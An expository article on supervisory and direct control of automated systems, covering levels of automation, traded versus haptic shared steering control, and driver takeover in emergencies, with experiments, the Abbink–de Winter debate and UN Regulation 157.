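# Supervisory and Direct Control of Autonomous Systems, and Switching Between Them in Emergencies

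## What direct and supervisory control are

Under direct control, a person watches what a machine does and continuously corrects its movement. Under supervisory control, a computer makes those corrections while the person sets the goals, watches the result and intervenes from time to time. A driver who steers by hand to stay in a lane is controlling the car directly, and becomes a supervisor after switching on lane-keeping and cruise control. Engineers worked out the distinction in the 1960s for remote robot arms that would work in places such as the Moon and the sea floor. It now applies to airliners, power stations, cars, and software that acts on a user's behalf.

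Supervision is usually easier than direct control. It becomes difficult in an emergency, when the computer fails or encounters something it cannot handle, and a person who may have had nothing to do for an hour has to act within seconds. Engineers and psychologists have argued for decades about how to divide the work between person and computer to handle such emergencies well, and their arguments depend on some fairly exact terms.

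### Who closes the loop

In a control loop, a sensor measures the state of something, a controller compares it with the desired state, an actuator makes a correction, and the sensor measures again. A person does the comparing and correcting in direct control, and a computer does them in supervisory control. In *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer (2016) treats the two as ends of a spectrum. At the direct end, the user moves the robot without automated help. At the supervisory end, the user and robot exchange very high-level commands and feedback, and the robot needs considerable intelligence of its own.

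The fullest early definition of supervisory control is in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), which came out of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop. It gives the term a strict and a looser sense. In the strict sense, people set initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a loop through sensors, effectors and the task environment. In the looser sense, the computer only summarizes data for display or expands a command into detailed movements without checking the outcome. The two can look the same to the operator, who sees and acts through the computer either way, but only in the strict case can the computer respond to new information without waiting for the person.

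The word "supervisory" comes from the workplace, where a manager gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed action and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. The automation is only a few relays, but the operator's work is typical of supervisory control in that it is intermittent and depends more on judgment than on hand-eye skill.

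### Moving one block in two ways

A master's thesis that Thomas Sheridan supervised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows both forms of control on a single task. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1966) simulated a robot hand on a computer screen. A subject had to grasp a rectangular block with two fingers, carry it across the screen and set it down in a narrow hole.

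Under direct control, the subject used one knob to set the fingers' horizontal speed, another to set their vertical speed, and switches to open and close them. The subject relied entirely on sight for feedback. If the block drifted too far right, the subject saw it and turned the knob back.

For supervisory control, McCandlish added three short programs that the subject could start with a switch. One grasped and lifted the block, one searched for the hole, and one lowered the block and let go. The programs used simulated touch sensors in the fingers. For example, if only one finger was touching the block, the grasping program shifted the hand sideways before gripping. While a program ran, the knobs had no effect. The subject got control back when the program finished, or could switch it off at any moment.

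People wanted such programs because of signal delay. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth must wait at least that long to see the effect of a command. An operator who steers continuously corrects an error, sees no change, and corrects it again, so the arm receives both corrections. McCandlish once watched an inexperienced operator fall into the resulting oscillation, with a delay of 3.2 seconds and a block that was slow to respond. More often, people adapt. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) put a delay between the master arm that an operator holds and the slave arm that copies it. Without instruction, most of his operators settled on a strategy he called "move-and-wait", in which they made a movement, stopped, and waited to see where the arm ended up before making the next one.

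Moving and waiting works, but the waits add up. If a task takes *T*₀ seconds without delay and the operator pauses *N* times for feedback, then with a delay of *d* seconds it takes roughly

*T* = *T*₀ + *N* × *d*

and so completion time should rise in a straight line as the delay grows. McCandlish found approximately that, up to the longest delay he tried. His three subjects (he was one of them) averaged between 72 and 91 seconds with no delay and between 230 and 287 seconds with a delay of 12.8 seconds. Put into the formula, those averages correspond to something like 11 to 17 full waits for each block moved.

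Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed putting a computer at the remote site instead of slowing the operator down. The computer would make limited decisions under supervision from home base. The fast loop between touch sensor and finger would then run entirely on the Moon, without delay, and only goals and reports would have to travel between the two sites. Sheridan later noted in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that supervisory control also had advantages when there was no delay, if avoiding a collision or holding on to a slipping object required a quicker reaction than the distant operator could manage. Of these two reasons, only the second applies to cars and aircraft, where the person sits next to the controls but may still be too slow.

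McCandlish's own test of the idea gave mixed results. With the 12.8-second delay, the three programs cut the average number of commands per run from 32 to 21 for one subject and from 24 to 16 for the other. Both found the task much easier, and one objected when he had to go back to the knobs. But the programs did not save time. The first subject took about 207 seconds with them and 210 in a comparable set of manual runs, while the second took 286 seconds with them and 230 without. When there was no delay, the job took about 50% longer with the programs, which irritated both men. McCandlish also suspected that the programs made people careless, though the difference in errors was not statistically significant. Supervision clearly saved effort in this test, but two subjects on a toy task cannot establish much.

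### The supervisor's five steps

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps. The supervisor plans what the computer should do, then instructs it by putting the plan into a form it can execute. The supervisor then monitors the execution and makes small adjustments, intervenes if necessary, and afterwards learns from the experience to plan better. For McCandlish's subjects, planning meant judging where to position the fingers before starting the grasping program, instructing meant pressing the program's switch, and intervening meant cancelling the program and going back to the knobs.

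The steps run at different speeds. While monitoring, the person looks and adjusts with little or no delay. Going from intervening back to giving new instructions takes longer, and applying lessons to plans takes longer still. On an ordinary day, the supervisor of a power station spends most of the shift monitoring, occasionally changing a set point (the target value that an automatic controller tries to hold).

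An emergency interrupts this pattern. A person who was monitoring, perhaps without adjusting anything, must intervene at once. Sheridan and Hennessy define intervening as breaking into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, carry out maintenance, or take emergency action by hand. In the last case, the person also switches from supervisory to direct control, with no time to plan.

The layered structure of supervisory systems makes the jump harder, because a person who works at the top layer sees little of what happens below. Sheridan and Hennessy regard this separation as efficient in normal operation, but they warn that it can make the state of the system very difficult to assess in abnormal operation.

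The 1984 workshop's reason for keeping a human supervisor was that, for most complex processes, a person handled non-routine circumstances far better than any computer-based optimal controller. This was partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria such a controller would need. Even then, automation handled some non-routine events. In a nuclear plant, automatic safeguards responded to the most extreme abnormalities, while the operators took the follow-up actions and managed milder failures. Much of the present dispute is about whether the workshop's general judgment still holds, and for which machines.

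### Trading control and sharing it

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) named two ways a person and a computer can work on the same task, and researchers still use those names. In traded control, the person and the computer do the task at different times, while in shared control they do it at the same time.

McCandlish's programs are an example of traded control, because the knobs stopped working while a program was running. So is ordinary cruise control, where either the system or the driver's foot sets the speed. An example of shared control is a steering wheel with a motor that pushes gently towards the centre of the lane while the driver also holds the wheel. The car follows the sum of the two forces. One car can use both kinds of control at once, with shared steering and traded speed (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared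 control versus traded control in driving*).

Researchers often use "shared control" for any system in which imperfect automation needs human help, but de Winter and colleagues object that this is too broad. They follow a stricter definition, which requires a person and a machine to act together, moment by moment, on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. A collision warning does not qualify because it only advises and leaves all the acting to the driver. The computer that keeps an unstable fighter aircraft in the air does not qualify either, because the pilot could not do that job by hand.

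Only traded control requires a handover, meaning a transfer of control from one party to the other. Control can pass from the person to the machine, either because a driver gives it away by pressing a button to start the automation or because automatic emergency braking takes it from a driver who has not reacted. The transfer that causes most concern is the takeover, in which the person resumes direct control. The machine often first issues a takeover request, a sound or light signalling that the person must act. The time budget is the time from this request until the machine can no longer cope or a collision would occur. If the person's takeover time is longer than the time budget, the request has come too late.

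### How much the machine does

Many arrangements are possible between a person deciding everything and a computer deciding everything. Sheridan and Verplank laid them out as a scale of ten levels, paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision | Decides alone |
| 2 | Lists the options | Chooses among them |
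| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | Chooses, and may ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects one action | Does it or does not |
| **5** | **Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves** | **Gives or withholds consent** |
| **6** | **Selects an action, announces it, and carries it out unless the person objects** | **May veto while there is time** |
| 7 | Does the whole job and reports afterwards | Reads the report |
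| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if its own rules call for it | Learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Determines whether to act and whether to report | Nothing |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator isn't paying attention. At Level 5 the system waits for approval, so a distracted operator can delay an urgent action. At Level 6 the system acts unless someone stops it, so a distracted operator can let a mistaken action through. Choosing between them means guessing which error is worse and how often the operator will be watching.

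The scale is easy to confuse with supervisory control, and Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, returned to these terms partly to sharpen the distinctions between them. A level on the scale describes how much authority the computer has over a decision, while supervisory control refers to who closes the loop. In adaptive automation, the machine's share of the task changes during operation, based on a rule or on measures of the person or the situation.

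A single scale also doesn't show which part of a task the computer does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage. A car's collision-warning system does much of the first two stages, watching the road and calculating when a crash is near, but leaves the braking to the driver. Automatic emergency braking covers all four. The term "degree of automation" combines the number of stages the machine covers with its authority in each. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the degree based on its effects on people, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

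The car industry has its own scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. The disputes about emergencies concern three of them.

- **Level 2:** The system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and correct the system without waiting for a signal.
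- **Level 3:** The system performs the whole driving task under limited conditions, such as motorway traffic in good weather. The driver may look away but has to take over on request.
- **Level 4:** The system performs the whole task within its limits and also deals with its own failures, by reaching a minimal risk condition such as a stop at the roadside. It needs nobody in the driving seat.

A Level 2 driver is a supervisor in the full sense. The description fits less well at Level 3, because a driver who is reading has stopped monitoring, which is how a supervisor is supposed to notice trouble. The system must instead detect its own limits and alert the driver in time. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), drivers remain legally responsible at Level 2, while manufacturers are liable at Level 3 and above. The report says this liability,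 together with high cost and weak demand, helps explain why BMW and Mercedes-Benz have been retreating from Level 3. At Level 4 a person may still help remotely, which AVSC (2026), an industry consortium, describes as an important support for driverless vehicles.

### The state of the person

The scales describe the machine. Three more terms describe the person who may have to take over from it.

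*Situation awareness* means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. De Winter and colleagues illustrate it with a parked sports car. An alert driver sees that its front wheel is turned, understands that the car may pull out, and expects to have to brake. A driver can fail at any of the three steps, for instance by seeing the turned wheel but not realizing that the car may pull out.

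*Workload* is the share of a person's mental and physical capacity that a task takes up at a given moment. Too much leads to errors, and too little makes it hard to stay attentive. Supervision tends to produce long stretches of low workload followed by a sudden peak when something goes wrong.

A person who has stopped following a process or acting on it is *out of the loop*. They are then slow to resume control and have to rebuild situation awareness under time pressure. Adding automation can therefore improve routine performance but make recovery from the automation's failures worse.

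Four positions on how to divide control start from different views of that danger. The first is that person and machine should share control continuously, so that the person stays involved in the task and no abrupt handover is necessary. The second, traded control, is that the machine should do the whole task whenever it can do it well and request a takeover when it cannot. De Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these two is better, and wrote their paper as a debate. The third is to use intermediate or adjustable levels of automation, which is meant to relieve people of routine work while keeping them involved in decisions. Endsley and Kaber tested this approach in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The fourth is that in urgent cases the machine should not rely on a person to take over, and must bring itself to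 a minimal risk condition.

Much of the disagreement is over facts, such as how many seconds people need to take over, how well they then perform, and whether being relieved of routine work reduces the awareness they will need later. The positions also depend on whether people can keep track of which mode a machine is in, and whether a remote operator can replace someone on site.

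## The case for sharing control continuously

In the debate by de Winter and colleagues, David Abbink, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, argues for shared control on the grounds that drivers who are responsible for catching the automation's failures must be in a fit state to do so. A driver who is out of the loop is not in that state, and may have only a second or two to recover. Abbink therefore concludes that drivers should keep steering throughout.

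Abbink does not object to the automation itself. The same cameras and software can serve either traded or shared control. He blames fatal crashes with inattentive drivers on the decision to let the car steer alone, and thinks "human error" is the wrong name for them. He thinks airlines can manage with traded control because their pilots are selected and trained, work in pairs and usually have much more time to recover. Most drivers are amateurs, and they will encounter the automation's limits more often.

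Abbink argues for shared control only until automation is reliable enough for car companies to take responsibility while it is active. After that, he thinks traded control is the best solution. De Winter cites Waymo's driverless taxis against him, and such taxis have spread a good deal since the debate appeared in 2022. But their passengers don't have to catch failures, so Abbink's argument doesn't cover them. Better automation would reduce the number of cars his argument applies to without refuting it.

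In *A topology of shared control systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) similarly argue that trading control may be preferable if a machine can predict accurately and early that it will need help, because the person can safely attend to something else in the meantime. Sharing control is most useful for safety where conditions can quickly move beyond what the designers planned for, because the machine may not detect when it should request a takeover.

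### Two pairs of hands on one wheel

Abbink defends *haptic* shared control, which works through touch. In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) require that the position of the wheel or stick still directly steers the machine.

In a car, the automation first calculates the steering angle it would choose, given the car's position and the road ahead. It compares this target with the actual angle of the steering wheel. A motor then twists the wheel towards the target with a torque that grows with the difference:

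*T* = *K* × (*θ*<sub>target</sub> − *θ*<sub>wheel</sub>)

This is the formula for a spring, so the wheel behaves as if a spring tied it to the automation's target angle, which changes as the road bends. The driver feels the pull and can relax and let the wheel turn, tense both arms to hold it still, or push the same way to turn it faster. The car follows the wheel's actual angle, so the driver has final control as long as the motor is too weak to overpower them.

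The stiffness *K* determines how hard it is for a driver to steer differently from the automation. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, used 5.96 newton-metres per radian for weak guidance and 18.46 for strong. To hold the wheel 30 degrees away from the automation's target, a driver would have to resist about 3 newton-metres with weak guidance and nearly 10 with strong. On a wheel of ordinary size, that is equivalent to a weight of 1.7 or 5 kilograms hanging from the rim. When *K* is zero, the driver steers manually, and when it is high enough, the car is fully automatic even if someone is holding the wheel. Choosing a value in between is difficult because high stiffness makes the automation hard to overrule when it is wrong, while low stiffness gives the driver little help when it is right. When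 Abbink and colleagues reviewed the field in 2011, most designers seemed to be finding the value by trial and error.

People also respond quickly to touch. In one experiment that Abbink and colleagues describe, when an obstacle suddenly appeared, the steering wheel became easier to turn away from it, but the driver still chose whether to go left or right. Drivers crashed less often with this help and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner, the time a car at 100 km/h takes to travel almost three metres.

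Engineers often explain shared control by comparing it to riding a horse. The rider decides where to go, the horse watches its footing, and each feels through the reins what the other is about to do. Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, turned the comparison into two settings for a car. On a "loose rein" the automation pushes strongly and does most of the driving. On a "tight rein" it pushes lightly and the driver does most of the driving. The driver keeps hold of the controls under both settings. Many driver-assistance systems instead cut out when the driver overrides them, and *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* mentions this on-off behaviour as a suspected cause of misuse and of drivers disengaging the system.

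De Winter objects to the comparison to horse riding because riding takes considerable skill and injures a lot of people, and because the comparison doesn't tell an engineer how to build anything. The second objection is a little harsh, since Flemisch and colleagues did build a version and put people in it.

### What happened when the automation failed

Abbink's evidence from routine driving is a simulator experiment, published with Mark Mulder and Erwin Boer in 2012, in which 42 people steered through curves. With haptic guidance, their largest deviation from the lane centre was 11% smaller than when they steered alone, and they reversed the wheel 16% less often. In the debate by de Winter and colleagues, Abbink says that driver and automation together did better than either separately. That holds only for automation that pushes gently. The experiment also tested stronger settings with no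 driver input, and full automation cut the largest deviation by 35%, compared with 11% for driver and automation together.

So if the aim is to stay in the middle of the lane, the driver might as well let go of the wheel. Abbink largely concedes this. He sees the main benefit of sharing control as coming when the automation fails, and his example is the experiment by Flemisch and colleagues.

Ten people drove a winding road with a 50 km/h limit in a moving-base simulator, using a sidestick that could push back. They drove manually, on a tight rein, on a loose rein and under full automation, which left them free to take their hands off the stick. At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a curve. All five people who were on a loose rein at that moment kept the car on the road, though some strayed briefly into the opposite lane. The other five were under full automation, and all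 of them drove off the road.

The 2022 debate describes this as a silent failure just before a curve, but according to the original paper, the failure happened in the curve and an acoustic warning announced it. If anything, the correction makes the result worse for full automation, because those five drivers left the road despite the warning.

Flemisch and colleagues called their data preliminary and asked readers to use them with caution. The main limitation is that the result comes from one failure at one point on one road, in a vehicle with an unfamiliar control. The small sample is a smaller problem. If five of the ten drivers were going to leave the road whatever the mode, the chance of all five falling in the same group would be 2 in 252, or less than 1%. De Winter replies that a complete loss of sensing at the worst possible moment is rare, and that investigators scrutinize such cases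 and engineers then remove the cause. That is a fair point about how often such failures happen, but it doesn't help a driver who experiences one.

Shared control can also cause problems when the automation fails. Petermeijer, Abbink and De Winter (2015), in *Should drivers be operating within an automation-free bandwidth?*, had 32 people drive with different kinds of haptic support and switched it off without warning near the end of each trial. Losing continuous guidance briefly disturbed the drivers' steering. Losing guidance that acted only when the car had drifted more than half a metre from the lane centre did not, although this kind of guidance kept the car less well centred. Drivers seem to come to rely on continuous guidance even while they are holding the wheel.

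Haptic guidance can also make an unavoidable handover less abrupt. *Transitioning back from SAE-L3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* tested 30 drivers in a simulator, who had to change lanes around a stationary car each time they took over. Each driver did ten takeovers with an abrupt return to manual steering and ten with haptic support. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that drivers with the support swerved less and kept a larger distance from the car ahead, but passed it with less room to the side. The support improved how they steered after the takeover, but they took just as long to react.

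This does not yet establish Abbink's central claim, that steering continuously keeps a person aware enough to catch errors. In 2011 Abbink and colleagues wrote that this "has not been proven yet". In 2018 Abbink and colleagues said that solid evidence for the advantage over traded control was still lacking, and blamed the somewhat self-confirming habit, in their own work too, of testing shared control against manual driving. In the 2022 debate, the third author, Bastiaan Petermeijer, writes that a driver who has used haptic guidance for a long time might keep their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

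### Faster driving and arguments over the wheel

De Winter's first complaint is that sharing control barely improves on manual driving. One of his examples is *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017), in which 24 people drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a lane 2.2 metres wide, leaving 20 centimetres between the car and the cones on each side when it was centred. With continuous guidance, the drivers' average distance from the lane centre fell from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres.

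With guidance, the same drivers spent only 3.4% of their time outside the cones, compared with 7.2% when steering alone, and they reported a much lower workload. The average gain of 1.3 centimetres seems trivial, but it obscures this difference because the car is nowhere near the edge most of the time. Time spent outside the lane surely matters more for safety than the average gain.

However, the drivers lost some of the benefit by driving faster. Nobody had told them how fast to go, and they averaged 113.3 km/h with guidance and 105.7 km/h without it. At the higher speed, a car has about 15% more kinetic energy in a crash. Psychologists use the term *behavioural adaptation* for people responding to a safety aid by taking more risk. Some of the benefit remained, because at a typical moment the guided drivers still had more time before they would cross the edge of the lane.

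Melman and colleagues also tested a remedy. They made the guidance fade out between 125 and 130 km/h, so that anyone driving faster had to steer alone. Average speed dropped back to 106.4 km/h, and the improvement in lane-keeping remained. On the test run, 14 of the 24 drivers never went fast enough to feel the guidance fade, but they had felt it in training, and knowing about it seems to have been enough. De Winter would rather fit a speed limiter, which makes speeding impossible. The speeding shows that sharing control can't solve every problem of automation, but it gives no reason to prefer trading control, because drivers in a simulator have also gone faster with adaptive cruise control, which is traded control.

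A more specific objection is that the driver and the automation can disagree about where to steer. If one wants to overtake and the other to stay in lane, they push against each other on the wheel until one gives way. This can be dangerous as well as annoying. In an early experiment that Abbink and colleagues discuss, drivers had to steer around objects placed in their lane, and they hit more of them with lane-keeping guidance than without it, because the guidance kept pulling them back towards the object. De Winter adds that drivers have relatively low trust in the lane-keeping assistance in production cars, partly because of discomfort, and that a driver who switches it off gets no benefit from it.

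Better design can remove much of the conflict. One lane-changing system makes the driver feel a slight "hill" between lanes, which becomes less steep when the indicator is on. In *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, a simulator experiment, more support in anticipating the next curve cut the torque conflict by 70% and the drivers' steering effort by 81%. But these gains come from making the automation steer as the driver intends, which is least likely when only one of them has detected a hazard.

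Traded control irritates drivers too. In 2022, Petermeijer compared traded and shared control on a test track, using the same steering software for both. The software steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Under traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over. Under shared control, they could nudge the car away while the automation kept running, but they felt it push back. Drivers preferred shared control, at least in that situation.

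### One second to swerve

De Winter's most serious objection is that a person who can correct the machine's mistakes can also spoil its correct actions. His main evidence is the emergency-steering study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, which he also uses as the basis for a calculation.

The 48 participants, aged 20 to 30, drove a simulated car at a fixed 60 km/h and had no brakes. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came in from the right and stopped in their lane about 17 metres ahead, leaving about one second before a collision. The automation then steered left around it. For a third of the drivers, the system disconnected the steering wheel during this manoeuvre, so they could feel the automation's steering but not affect it. The rest shared the wheel with the automation, half of them with strong guidance and half with weak guidance.

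Each driver met eight obstacles with the automation working, but on the last run it failed. Half of the drivers met an obstacle and got no help. The other half met no obstacle, but the automation swerved into oncoming traffic. The collisions were as follows:

| | Automation worked (128 obstacles) | Automation swerved wrongly (8 cases) | Automation did nothing (8 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
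| Full automation | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Strong guidance | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Weak guidance | 29 | 3 | 2 |

The zero is no surprise, since the automation was following a path around each obstacle and nobody could interfere. On these figures, weak guidance hardly helped, since drivers who had it hit 23% of the obstacles when the automation was helping them and 25% (two of eight) when it did nothing.

Strong guidance prevented most collisions, but when it swerved wrongly, it was nearly as bad as full automation. Drivers formally had final authority over the steering, but they said afterwards that they had recognized the fault and could not overpower the wheel in the second they had.

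When the automation did nothing, drivers in every group steered by hand without interference, so any difference between groups must come from what the drivers had learned to expect or from chance. The drivers used to full automation hit six of the eight obstacles and reported that they had been relying on the automation. Abbink would predict this pattern, but with so few drivers, the differences were not statistically significant.

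De Winter combines the first two columns of results. If the automation acts correctly in a share *r* of emergencies and swerves wrongly in the rest, then

collisions per 1,000 = 1,000 × [*r* × *c*<sub>right</sub> + (1 − *r*) × *c*<sub>wrong</sub>]

where the two *c*'s are the collision rates in the experiment. For strong guidance at 99% reliability, this means 990 × 6/128, or about 46, plus 10 × 7/8, or about 9, for a total of 55. The same sum gives 10 for full automation and 228 for weak guidance. De Winter adds that full automation would still come out ahead if it were right only 75% of the time. Here are the totals at several levels of reliability.

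| Automation acts correctly | Full automation | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |

His remark about 75% is barely correct. Weak guidance outperforms full automation once reliability falls below 73.4%, and strong guidance does so below 72.7%, where the original ranking is fully reversed. These thresholds are rough, because one more collision among the eight weak-guidance drivers who met a wrong swerve would move the 73.4% threshold to 69%, and one fewer would move it to 77%. If the automation instead fails by doing nothing, strong guidance beats full automation at any reliability below about 84%, while weak guidance does so only below about 69%.

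The wrong swerves in the experiment happened when there was no emergency, so they can't sensibly be counted in a figure like "99% of emergencies". Failures of this kind build up over all the ordinary kilometres in which nothing is in the way. This is a problem for De Winter's argument, which otherwise appears to win easily, since no manufacturer would sell emergency steering that was wrong a quarter of the time.

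Counting false swerves per genuine emergency is more revealing. The 73.4% threshold is equivalent to 0.36 false swerves per emergency, or about one for every 2.8 emergencies. If, for illustration, a driver needs emergency steering once in 100,000 kilometres, full automation beats weak guidance only if it swerves falsely less than once in about 276,000 kilometres. This is much stricter than being right three times in four, and whether a system meets it depends on its false-alarm rate in normal traffic, which this experiment did not measure.

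In the experiment, every false swerve also met oncoming traffic, which makes full automation look worse than it would on real roads. If only one in ten false swerves did so, and the others were harmless, the limit would relax to one false swerve in about 28,000 kilometres. So the answer could go either way, and the figures 10, 55 and 228 are best read as illustrative.

It is also unclear whether the experiment bears on Abbink's argument, because every driver was steering by hand until the obstacle appeared, so nobody had been out of the loop. The study tests whether the driver or the machine should prevail when they steer against each other in the last second. It can't show what an hour of supervising does to a driver. Abbink wants to leave emergency steering and automatic emergency braking out of the debate because they act only in the last moments, when a person is too slow. De Winter accuses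 him of protecting his theory by removing the counterexamples. Abbink's distinction is reasonable, but by making it he concedes that the machine should overrule the driver in some emergencies.

A related experiment in *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared haptic sharing with two forms of traded control. In one, the driver started the trade with a button, and in the other, the automation stepped in when it expected a collision. Driver and automation together performed best overall with haptic sharing, though drivers still hit some obstacles when the automation had no fault.

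Since strong guidance is better when the automation is right and weak guidance is better when it swerves wrongly, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making the guidance stronger when the automation's confidence is higher. This would work well for errors made with low confidence, but if the system detected a nonexistent pedestrian with high confidence, it would push hard toward an unnecessary swerve.

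### Petermeijer's settlement

In the debate by de Winter and colleagues, Petermeijer asks how two colleagues looking at the same research could disagree so thoroughly. He answers that they have different roads in mind. De Winter assumes that automation can already handle most surroundings, or soon will, while Abbink assumes that it will be unable to handle even moderately complicated ones for years.

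He therefore proposes choosing between trading and sharing control according to the complexity of the environment. On a motorway, where lanes are clear and traffic is orderly, the automation seldom fails and can usually give long notice when it needs help, so trading works well, especially if the car can bring itself to safety when nobody responds. In moderately complex environments, the limits of the automation are harder to predict, and sharing is better because a driver who is already steering can correct an error as it happens. In the densest city traffic, even shared control may have to be switched off, leaving the driver to steer alone.

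Petermeijer draws this as three hypothetical curves, for traded, shared and manual control, plotting performance against complexity. Experiments support the general shape at a few points, such as the accuracy of automatic steering on motorways, but the places where the curves cross are guesses, and they will move as the automation improves. To locate them, researchers would have to test the same steering software under both traded and shared control, in traffic difficult enough to make it fail.

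Complexity affects the choice through the time drivers have to take over. They make few mistakes when this time budget is long but many when it is short, and in a city nobody knows in advance how long it will be. Petermeijer concludes that urban drivers should either share control or, if the car steers itself, keep their hands near the wheel at all times.

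## The case for letting the machine control and the person take over on request

Petermeijer would leave motorway driving to traded control, which vehicle law in many countries already allows. Under a United Nations regulation, a car may drive itself on a motorway as long as the person in the driving seat stays available to take over on request. De Winter thinks driving in general should use traded control. He begins his argument with routine driving, where machines are plainly better than people.

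De Winter and colleagues reproduce data from a 1998 vehicle test in which an automatic controller followed magnets buried along the middle of the lane and held its course more accurately than a human driver. Modern cars can use cameras instead of magnets. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, considers the list well out of date because sensors and computers have overtaken people at many of the things Fitts said people did better.

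De Winter also points to the roughly 1.35 million road deaths a year, most of which he attributes to human error, often something as ordinary as running a red light. He concludes that handing control to automation, where feasible, is a moral imperative. Petermeijer thinks the statistic is weaker evidence than it seems. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so they are blamed by default if the car works as designed. A count of human errors also can't show how many of those crashes a machine would have avoided, or how many new ones it would have caused.

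Letting the machine control also frees the person to think. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, cited in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), pilots reported more planning under autopilot when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because they did not have to fly by hand at the same time. In abnormal environmental conditions they reported planning less deeply under autopilot, presumably because it was already dealing with the conditions. The benefit therefore depends on how people use the freed attention, since a driver who reads the news is no better prepared to take over.

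Trading control also makes it easier to say who was driving when a crash happened, because only one party drives at a time. Under shared control, it may be hard to separate the person's force on the wheel from the machine's. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page, describes an ALKS as performing the driving task "instead of the driver".

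That clarity is only useful if legal responsibility moves with the steering, and at Level 2 it doesn't. Abbink cites a 2022 study by Beckers and others that described a crash caused by a sudden automation failure, a crash that an alert driver could in principle have prevented. Respondents blamed the driver rather than the manufacturer or the legislator, which Abbink regards as scapegoating. The result is at least an argument for Level 3 over Level 2, since a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away.

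### Is human-centred automation a contradiction?

De Winter takes some of his argument from Sheridan's (1995) *Human centered automation: oxymoron or common sense?* Human-centred automation is designed around the people who work with it, usually with a person in charge. Sheridan suggested that the idea may be a contradiction, because a system seems to be automatic to the extent that it works without a person, so making it more human-centred would make it less automatic. He also doubted that keeping a person in the loop always helps, because human input can be slow and unreliable. His examples were high-speed trains and nuclear plants, whose designers keep operators' hands off the controls in critical situations.

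De Winter uses this against shared control, which he also calls an oxymoron. But Sheridan's doubts apply just as well to traded control. Sheridan describes the person as a monitor, a supervisor and a backup for when the automation fails, and warns that people may not perform well in that role, which is the one a driver has when the car steers itself. The train and reactor examples don't support De Winter's case much either, because in them the machine keeps control at the critical moment, whereas a takeover request gives it back to a person. To defend takeovers, he needs to show that the request comes before the situation is critical and that someone fit to respond is there.

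### What airlines have that drivers lack

Airlines come fairly close to meeting both conditions. They have the trained pairs of pilots that Abbink mentions, along with strict procedures, checklists and help from air traffic control. One pilot can fly the aircraft while the other works out what has gone wrong, and with a checklist neither has to rely on memory under stress.

Pilots also usually have more time than drivers. The collision-avoidance system on an airliner advises the crew to climb or descend about 15 to 35 seconds before the other aircraft would be closest, and the crew should respond within 5 seconds. A collision warning in a car leaves the driver a few seconds at most. Even so, the US Federal Aviation Administration was concerned about pilots losing their skills, and in 2017 it asked airlines to encourage them to fly by hand when conditions permit.

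De Winter objects to this account of aviation. He says airlines automated flying because long-haul pilots could not practically follow a precise path by hand for hours, and because automation saves fuel. He is probably right about why airlines adopted autopilots, but Abbink's list of supports seems to better explain what makes it safe for pilots to take over from an autopilot. Private drivers have almost none of these supports, so a car that trades control has to make up for their absence in another way.

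### A takeover under Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation. It relies mainly on advance notice and on the car's ability to stop by itself. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020).

The original speed limit was 60 km/h, which suited traffic jams. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during its own safety stop. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened and must switch the system on deliberately.

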